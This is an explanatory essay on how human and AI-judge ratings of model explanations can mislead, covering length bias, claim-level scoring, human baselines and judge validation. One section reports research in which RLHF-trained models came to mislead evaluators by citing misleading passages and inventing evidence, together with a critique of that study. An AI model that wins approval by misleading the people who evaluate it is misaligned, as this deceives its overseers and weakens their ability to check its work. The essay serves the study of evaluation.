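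In the exam-problem experiment, participants said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the reasoning traces, although people shown traces judged slightly more answers correctly. Participants accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful. Their judgments were correct 56% of the time with helpful traces and 67% with unhelpful ones, so unconvincing traces seem to have helped them recognize wrong answers.

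The arguments for and against showed the reverse pattern. People judged 64% of answers correctly when they found these arguments helpful and 51% when they didn't. Helpfulness ratings may be more informative when the explanation isn't meant to persuade, although the groups are small.

Ratings of informativeness can also favour the wrong side of an argument. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued either for it or against it. People rated the model as more informative when it argued for the theory. The case for a conspiracy theory may contain more that people haven't heard before.

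Researchers could test directly whether emotion rationales are useful. They could ask people who write posts to rate their own situations, then have readers estimate those ratings before and after seeing a rationale. If ChatGPT's rationales brought readers closer to the writers' ratings than human rationales did, their higher usefulness score would be justified.

### Training a model to win approval

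If approval and correctness can differ, a model trained on human approval might get higher approval without becoming more correct. Developers commonly train models this way, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a "reward model" to predict what people will approve of, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well on the reward model.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how RLHF affected people's judgement of a model's work. In one task, the model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. Evaluators could read the story and had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a short program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could run tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

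After the models were trained, evaluators approved 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points more of their answers in two versions of the story task and 14.3 points more in the programming task, but correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 46.7% to 70.2% in the two story versions, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, so they hadn't become lazier.

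The trained models' wrong answers were more consistent and seemed better supported. In the story task, the models sometimes picked out misleading passages or invented evidence, and evaluators found their inventions more convincing than the untrained model's. In the programming task, wrong programs often passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote.

But the training had serious flaws. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model was never given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it.

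When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did this for only one version of the story task and didn't repeat the human evaluation.

In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues defend the set-up as realistic. They point out that many developers shorten long inputs and that people with limited time can't check a long text. Given this defence, the experiment is good evidence that training can make wrong answers more acceptable when the reward doesn't depend on the source, but not that ordinary training on human ratings does.

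## Using human ratings as the benchmark

Researchers often summarize comparisons like the emotion study by saying that a model "performs on par with human annotators". Readers may take this to mean that the model could replace the annotators, or that it explains things as well as people do. Ratings alone rarely support either conclusion, because they depend so much on who wrote the human texts, what the researchers asked the raters, and how many texts the raters saw. Several methods can make these comparisons more informative, but they take time and money, and some remove real differences in quality along with the bias.

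### What "on par" can mean

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in AI models. It points out that developers sometimes write that a model scores "above human average" without explaining how expert those humans were. The phrase "on par with human annotators" also leaves out how expert the annotators were.

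In the emotion study, pairs of crowdworkers gave ChatGPT's rationales higher scores for factuality and usefulness than those of two linguistics students. The comparison used 65 items on which three models had roughly agreed with an annotator, and the students had spent about 75 seconds on each question. With these details included, few people would conclude that ChatGPT explains emotions better than humans do.

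Researchers who call two scores "on par" have usually only failed to find a difference, but the phrase also suggests that they have shown the scores to be equal. ChatGPT and the students tied on relevance, at 0.88 each. If individual scores varied as much as that average allows, the standard error of the difference is about 0.05, and the 95% interval runs from about -0.10 to 0.10. The true difference could therefore be nearly as large as the gap on factuality, despite the exact tie.

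To claim equality, researchers should decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, then collect enough ratings for the whole interval to fall inside that margin. By the same worst-case calculation, a margin of 0.05 requires about 325 rationales from each source, five times the 65 from ChatGPT.

Small studies often miss real differences between systems. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) estimates that a study with 100 articles has about a 20% chance of detecting a slight difference between two summarisation systems. With 500 articles, the chance is still only about 50%.

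### Counting claims

Claim-level scoring means splitting a text into individual claims and checking each one. It produces a precision score, which is the share of the text's claims that are correct, and a coverage score, which is the share of the needed points that the text makes.

Suppose a forum post reads, "The clinic closed on Friday and nobody told me when it will open again. I rang the health board twice and got no answer. I have tablets for nine more days." The explanation should say why the narrator's sense of control is rated low, at 2 out of 9. People who haven't seen any explanations read the post and list three points that a good one should make: nobody has told the narrator when the clinic will reopen, their calls went unanswered, and the remaining tablets give them a little time.

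A short rationale might be, "The narrator has little control because nobody answered their calls." A long one might be, "The narrator has little control because the clinic closed on Friday and nobody told them when it will open again. They rang the health board twice and got no answer. They take tablets, which have already run out." A third version pads the short rationale with "The clinic closed on Friday, and the narrator takes tablets." In all three, "The narrator has little control" only repeats the rating, so it doesn't count as a claim.

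| Rationale | Correct claims | Precision | Needed points made | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 of 1 | 100% | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Short, padded | 3 of 3 | 100% | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Long | 4 of 5 | 80% | 2 of 3 | 67% |

A rater answering the emotion study's factuality question could reasonably mark both the short and the long rationale "minor error", the short one for its omissions and the long one for its false statement about the tablets, so both would score 0.5. With separate scores for completeness and accuracy, a reader can see that the long rationale is more complete but less accurate, and can decide which matters more.

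Padding the short rationale with true statements doesn't improve either score. But adding one true statement to the long rationale would raise its precision from 80% to 83% without removing any false claims, so researchers should report the number of false claims as well as the percentage.

Liu and colleagues used this approach to measure coverage in news summaries. They split human-written reference summaries into "atomic content units", each a single fact with just enough context to make sense. Crowdworkers then checked whether each fact appeared in a system's summary, and the summary's score was the share of facts it contained. Raters agreed well on these decisions, with an alpha of about 0.75. When workers from the same pool scored whole summaries from 1 to 5, alpha was between 0.22 and 0.35.

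The researchers compared three versions of the 1 to 5 rating. Some raters saw only the summary and rated how much they liked it. Others rated how well it covered the article's important points, and a third group rated how closely its content matched the reference summary.

| Summary | Average words | Summary alone | With the article | Against the reference | Content units matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
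| GPT-3 | 69.5 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 26.8% |
| BART | 69.5 | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 36.7% |
| BRIO | 66.4 | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 42.9% |
| T0 | 61.6 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 29.5% |
| Human reference | 54.9 | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | – |

As in the emotion study, a large model's text came first and the human text came last. But raters put the summaries in the same order whether or not they had the article. Across a larger group of 12 systems, the scores given with and without the article had a correlation of 0.93. People can't tell what a summary leaves out of an article they haven't seen, so the raters who had the article seem to have relied heavily on how much they liked the summary.

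In a small check on four raters, a rater's score with the article was more closely related to that same rater's score without it (0.40) than to other raters' scores with it (0.19). Raters of a rationale may also rely partly on judgments they would make without the post, even when they can see it. Researchers could easily test this by asking another group to score the rationales for factuality without seeing the post. If ChatGPT's lead was just as large, the original ratings would be weak evidence of how well the rationales agree with the post.

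Summary length probably explains some of the preference, since the scores raters gave when shown the article correlated with length at 0.88 across the 12 systems. But length can't explain GPT-3's lead over BART, because their summaries were equally long on average.

GPT-3's low score for content units doesn't prove that its summaries were worse. The units came from the reference summaries, which raters liked least, so a summary that picked different facts lost points even if its choices were better. The reference would score 100% by definition. A study that compared human and model rationales this way would guarantee the human rationales the top score, so the list of needed points has to come from people who wrote neither text.

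A more recent method applies similar arithmetic to explanations. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, built a system that explains why a model is unsure about a factual claim. The system finds pairs of phrases in the claim and the evidence that agree or conflict, then asks the model to write an explanation around the three pairs that most influenced its answer. The researchers calculate two scores:

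coverage = supplied pairs that the explanation mentions ÷ all supplied pairs

extraneous share = mentioned pairs that were not supplied ÷ all mentioned pairs

In one version of the system, the researchers also steer the model's attention towards the supplied phrases while it writes. On a set of health claims, this raised a Qwen model's coverage from 0.33 to 0.44 and lowered its extraneous share from 0.68 to 0.53. With a reasoning model, coverage rose from 0.58 to 0.67, but the extraneous share also rose, from 0.59 to 0.64. This difference would be lost in a single score. Neither score measures whether the explanation is correct, and the "needed" pairs are the ones that influenced the model, which may not be the ones a reader needs.

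Claim-level scoring takes a lot of work. Liu and colleagues wrote all the content units themselves, and their project took more than 150 hours of in-house annotation. They also concede that a practical definition of an atomic fact may be impossible. *QAPyramid* (2024) criticises the method because different people split the same text into units of different sizes. In the clinic example, someone who counts the two calls and the lack of an answer as separate claims would give the long rationale a precision of 83% instead of 80%. Coverage is less affected when every rationale is checked against the same list.

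Language models could do the splitting, but that may not work well for rationales, which are usually only a sentence or two long. In *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024), people judged model-written units to be about as good as human-written ones, but the human-written units worked substantially better for scoring individual summaries of shorter texts. The people judging the units must therefore have overlooked something.

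Interpretations are also hard to score, because the post often doesn't settle whether they are right. Checkers need a third option besides "right" and "wrong" for such claims, and researchers should report how often they used it. Otherwise the method would reward writers who restate the post without explaining it.

### Adjusting for length

An easier fix keeps the original ratings and removes the effect of length statistically. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does this for a widely used chatbot test. In AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and the win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate was easy to manipulate. Against its own ordinary answers, the baseline model had a win rate of 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible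 and 22.9% when told to be concise.

Their correction starts with a formula that predicts the judge's choices:

P(win) = logistic(*M* + *φ* × tanh(*d* ÷ *s*) + *I*)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. *M* is the tested model's advantage over the baseline, and *I* adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. The middle term is the effect of length. In it, *d* is the two answers' difference in length, *s* is the standard deviation of such differences, and *φ* is how strongly length affects the judge's choices. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length matters less.

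After fitting the formula to the judge's actual choices, the researchers set the difference in length to zero and average over the instructions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic(*M* + *I*)

For example, suppose two models are equally good (*M* and *I* are both 0), *φ* is 1, and the tested model's answers are longer by one standard deviation. The length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, which gives a raw win rate of 68%. Without the length term, the win rate is 50%.

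The correction removed most of the reward for verbosity. The baseline model's win rate now ranged from 41.9% when its answers were concise to 51.6% when they were verbose. The ranking of models also came closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although this increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

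Researchers could adapt the formula to rationales by replacing the model with the writer and the instruction with the item. This would work only if the students' and ChatGPT's rationales overlapped in length. If the students nearly always wrote one sentence and ChatGPT nearly always wrote two, the calculation could not separate the effect of length from that of the writer.

The more serious problem is that the extra length can be useful content. A writer who adds a missing reason makes a rationale both better and longer, but the formula treats some of that improvement as an effect of length and removes it. In the example above, the win rate would also fall from 68% to 50% if the extra words contained a good argument. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people want to compare answers as if they were equally long.

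*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) shows how large this problem can be. The study compares three sets of GPT-4 answers with the usual AlpacaEval baseline, and then with baseline answers of similar length. The table gives the win rates from human raters and from the AI judge.

| GPT-4's answers | People | Judge | Judge, length-controlled | People, similar lengths |
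|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Enhanced for quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

The statistical adjustment eliminated the lead of the quality-enhanced answers. But people still preferred those answers 58.9% of the time when the alternative was about the same length, so the adjustment seems to have removed some of the effect of real quality along with the bias.

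In all three rows, matching the lengths roughly halved the distance between people's win rate and 50%. Bias may account for less than half of each original lead or deficit, because the longer baseline answers may also have been better, in which case matching the lengths also removed some of the difference in quality.

Liu and colleagues faced the same choice with their content units. The GSum system matched 44.5% of the units with summaries averaging 78 words, and GLOBAL matched 36.4% with 56 words. A penalty for exceeding the reference's length reduced these scores to 34.9% and 34.1%, nearly erasing GSum's lead, although its readers would still have learned more of the facts. Liu and colleagues recommend treating length as a separate aspect of quality, which seems to me the right default for rationales too.

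Until better evidence is available, researchers can report the raw and adjusted results together. A lead that remains after the adjustment is fairly convincing, while one that disappears could be due to either bias or content.

### Separate scales for coverage and redundancy

Researchers can ask raters about the good and bad effects of length separately, instead of correcting for length afterwards. Sun and colleagues did this in a study that also forms a chapter of Sun's dissertation. Twelve people ranked model-written explanations for 40 claims. Each claim had three explanations, which three of the twelve people ranked on coverage (whether an explanation included the important points) and non-redundancy (whether it avoided repeated or irrelevant material). Both scales come from a 2020 study of fact-checking explanations, whose definitions appear in *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024).

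Adding a missing reason to an explanation should improve its rank for coverage without hurting its rank for non-redundancy. Padding should only hurt its rank for non-redundancy. If padding also improves the coverage rank, as it did in the peer-review experiment, the raters are responding to length.

The results are weaker than they first appear. Explanations from the new system ranked first 72% of the time for coverage and 76% for non-redundancy, compared with 28% and 25% for those from an ordinary prompt. Random ranking would put the new system first about 67% of the time, because it produced two of the three explanations in each set. Agreement among the raters was also low, with Kendall's W (0 for no agreement, 1 for complete agreement) below 0.16 in 18 of 20 cases.

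Raters may not judge each quality separately even when each has its own question, and every extra question makes the task longer and more tiring. Asking raters to underline redundant words or name the missing point would probably help, but it would take even more time.

Researchers can also measure redundancy without raters. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) collected 304 requests that need only a very short reply and wrote the shortest correct, clear and sufficient answer to each. A model's score is the number of characters it writes beyond that answer. If the answer is "Paris", a model that replies "The capital of France is Paris." has written 26 extra characters.

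This works because people can agree on what is enough. Borisov and colleagues rewrote or removed requests when reviewers kept disagreeing about what was enough, and rationales would probably cause such disagreements often. The raters marked down the annotator's 14-word rationale about masks, apparently because it overlooked the school's role, even though it might look like a minimal answer.

Another approach is to infer from people's preferences which qualities they value. Li and colleagues scored model-written responses, mostly to mathematical and logical questions, on 12 attributes such as correctness, completeness, repetition and grammar. They then trained a statistical model to predict from these scores which response people had preferred. By their estimate, correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the attributes that contributed most to the predictions.

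Completeness mattered to people, which suggests that they sometimes prefer longer texts for a good reason. Plausibility mattered too, which is less reassuring because a false response can also sound right. But correct responses usually sound right, so this kind of analysis can't establish whether people were responding to correctness or plausibility.

The attribute scores came mostly from AI judges, and the results depended on the judge. On one set of questions, conciseness counted against a response when GPT-4o was the judge and in its favour when Gemini was. Three of the researchers gave the human scores. The study compares models only with each other, so it can't show why people prefer a model's rationale to a human one.

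Even so, a profile of several attributes is more informative than a win rate. Claude-v1, for example, was among the three best models overall but did poorly on repetition. A similar profile for the emotion study might have helped researchers choose between ChatGPT's rationales and the students' by showing that ChatGPT's were more complete, more repetitive and about equally accurate.

### A fair human baseline

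These methods don't help if the human texts are poor for reasons unrelated to human ability, as many crowd-written explanations in older collections were. McCaslin and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts, ask developers to describe the people in a human baseline, how they recruited them and got them to perform well, and how the human test differed from the AI one. They also ask for measures of uncertainty and, where people do the grading, of agreement between graders.

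Their standard covers only reporting, so a study could meet it with a very weak baseline, but readers could see the weakness from the answers. In the emotion study, for instance, the answers would show how quickly the students had to work and that the researchers filtered the human and model rationales differently.

A fairer comparison would give the annotators and the model the same instructions, sample rationales and length limit. The annotators would need more time than the model, which can write a rationale in seconds. They should have enough that more would not improve their work, and they should be paid by the hour so that they have no reason to rush. The researchers should also recruit enough annotators that the result doesn't depend on one person's habits.

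This is feasible. If ten people each explained the same 65 ratings and spent five minutes on each, the writing would take about 54 hours, compared with the roughly 140 hours the two students in the emotion study spent on their annotations, at half an hour per post. The rating would take more work than the writing, since there would be 650 human rationales to score instead of 108. Researchers could reduce that work by having raters score a random sample from each writer.

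A length limit has its own drawback, because it tests how well people and models write to a fixed length, which may not be how either would normally write. Researchers could collect explanations written with and without the limit from every writer. If the model scores higher only without the limit, its advantage probably comes from writing more, although the extra material may still be useful.

Which annotators to compare a model with depends on the question, so careful, well-paid ones aren't always the right choice. A company deciding whether a model could replace its current annotators should compare the model with those annotators, working at their usual speed. The emotion study's students are a reasonable baseline for that question, but a poor one for whether people can explain emotions as well as ChatGPT.

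### Automatic judges that share the raters' bias

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model as the judge. They usually check the judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. This check is circular if people and the judge share a bias.

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of rationales and always choose the longer one, which is actually better in only 60 pairs. A judge that also always chooses the longer one will agree with the raters every time but be right only 60% of the time. A perfect judge will agree with the raters only 60% of the time, so anyone who picks the judge with the higher agreement will pick the worse one.

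AlpacaEval's developers originally did not correct its automated judge for length because they found that people had similar biases. Dubois and colleagues later added the correction and tested it against Chatbot Arena, although they acknowledge that Arena users may pay more attention to surface features than to factuality. The correction raised the correlation with Arena's rankings, which shows that the judge now ranks models more as those users do, but not that it ranks them more accurately.

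Test pairs with a known right answer avoid the circularity. *Judging the Judges* used two sets. In 50 pairs, one answer was a longer version of the other with no new facts, so a judge should not prefer it. In another 25, one answer was complete and the other stopped after about 40% of the text, so a judge should prefer the longer one. A rater that judges only by length will choose the longer answer in every pair, while one that judges by content will do so only in the second set.

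All five judges did well on the second set, choosing the complete answer in 88% to 100% of pairs, but they differed on the first. The table shows each judge's agreement with people on 400 ordinary comparisons and its preference for filler, which is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

| Judge | Preference for filler | Agreement with people |
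|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 65.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 58.0% |

Llama and GPT-4o agreed with people equally often, but Llama strongly preferred answers with filler and GPT-4o didn't, so agreement with people didn't reveal the bias. Claude, the only judge that leaned towards the shorter answers, agreed with people least. This is weak evidence that a preference for shorter answers lowers agreement, because there were only five judges and Claude may have differed from people for other reasons.

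Raising agreement doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Gemini Flash's agreement rose from 63.5% to 71.0% when a more elaborate prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on several criteria, and showed each pair in both orders. But none of the strategies in the study reduced the preference for filler consistently across judges.

The test is limited because Gemini Flash wrote the filler, and people may pad their texts differently. An answer that stops less than halfway through is also easier to recognise as incomplete than a rationale that omits one relevant detail. Researchers could test rationales more directly by adding a restatement of the post to some human rationales and a relevant reason that the writer left out to others. Giving the same pairs to human raters would show whether they share the judge's bias, which matters more when developers train models on the approval of either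 the judge or human raters.

### When the human answer is wrong

Some model wins may also reflect worse human text rather than bias. Even an answer key from experts can be too narrow. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked experts for 50 unpublished research problems with known solutions. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of the final answers right. After the final runs, an automated analysis showed that two problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, so the researchers' key accepts the conventions they had seen used. A key with only the experts' own answers could have marked a sound answer wrong.

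When researchers grade a model against human answers, the model can't score higher than those answers. If three of 50 expert solutions were wrong and nobody noticed, a perfect system would score 94%, because its correct answers to those three problems would be marked wrong. When raters score both texts instead, they can give the model's a higher score, and should do so if it is better.

Two people can answer a question about emotions differently without either being wrong, which is much less likely with a physics problem. The two students often disagreed, but the study still used their ratings as the correct answers.

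The emotion study's filter dropped items with large disagreements, whoever was right. It would probably have removed cases where ChatGPT understood a post much better than the student did, along with ChatGPT's own misreadings.

Researchers can look for errors in the human answers by having someone recheck disagreements without knowing which answer came from the model. They should also recheck a sample of the agreements, because rechecking only the disagreements can raise the model's score but never lower it. Skipping the agreements matters little in the physics test, where the answers are numbers that are hard to guess, so a wrong answer is unlikely to match a wrong key. It matters more for ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, where a model and an annotator can easily make the same mistake.

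A physicist can check a result by redoing the calculation, but rereading a post can't settle what its narrator felt. The person who wrote the post could at least say which rationale describes their situation better, although they may misremember it and finding them takes effort.
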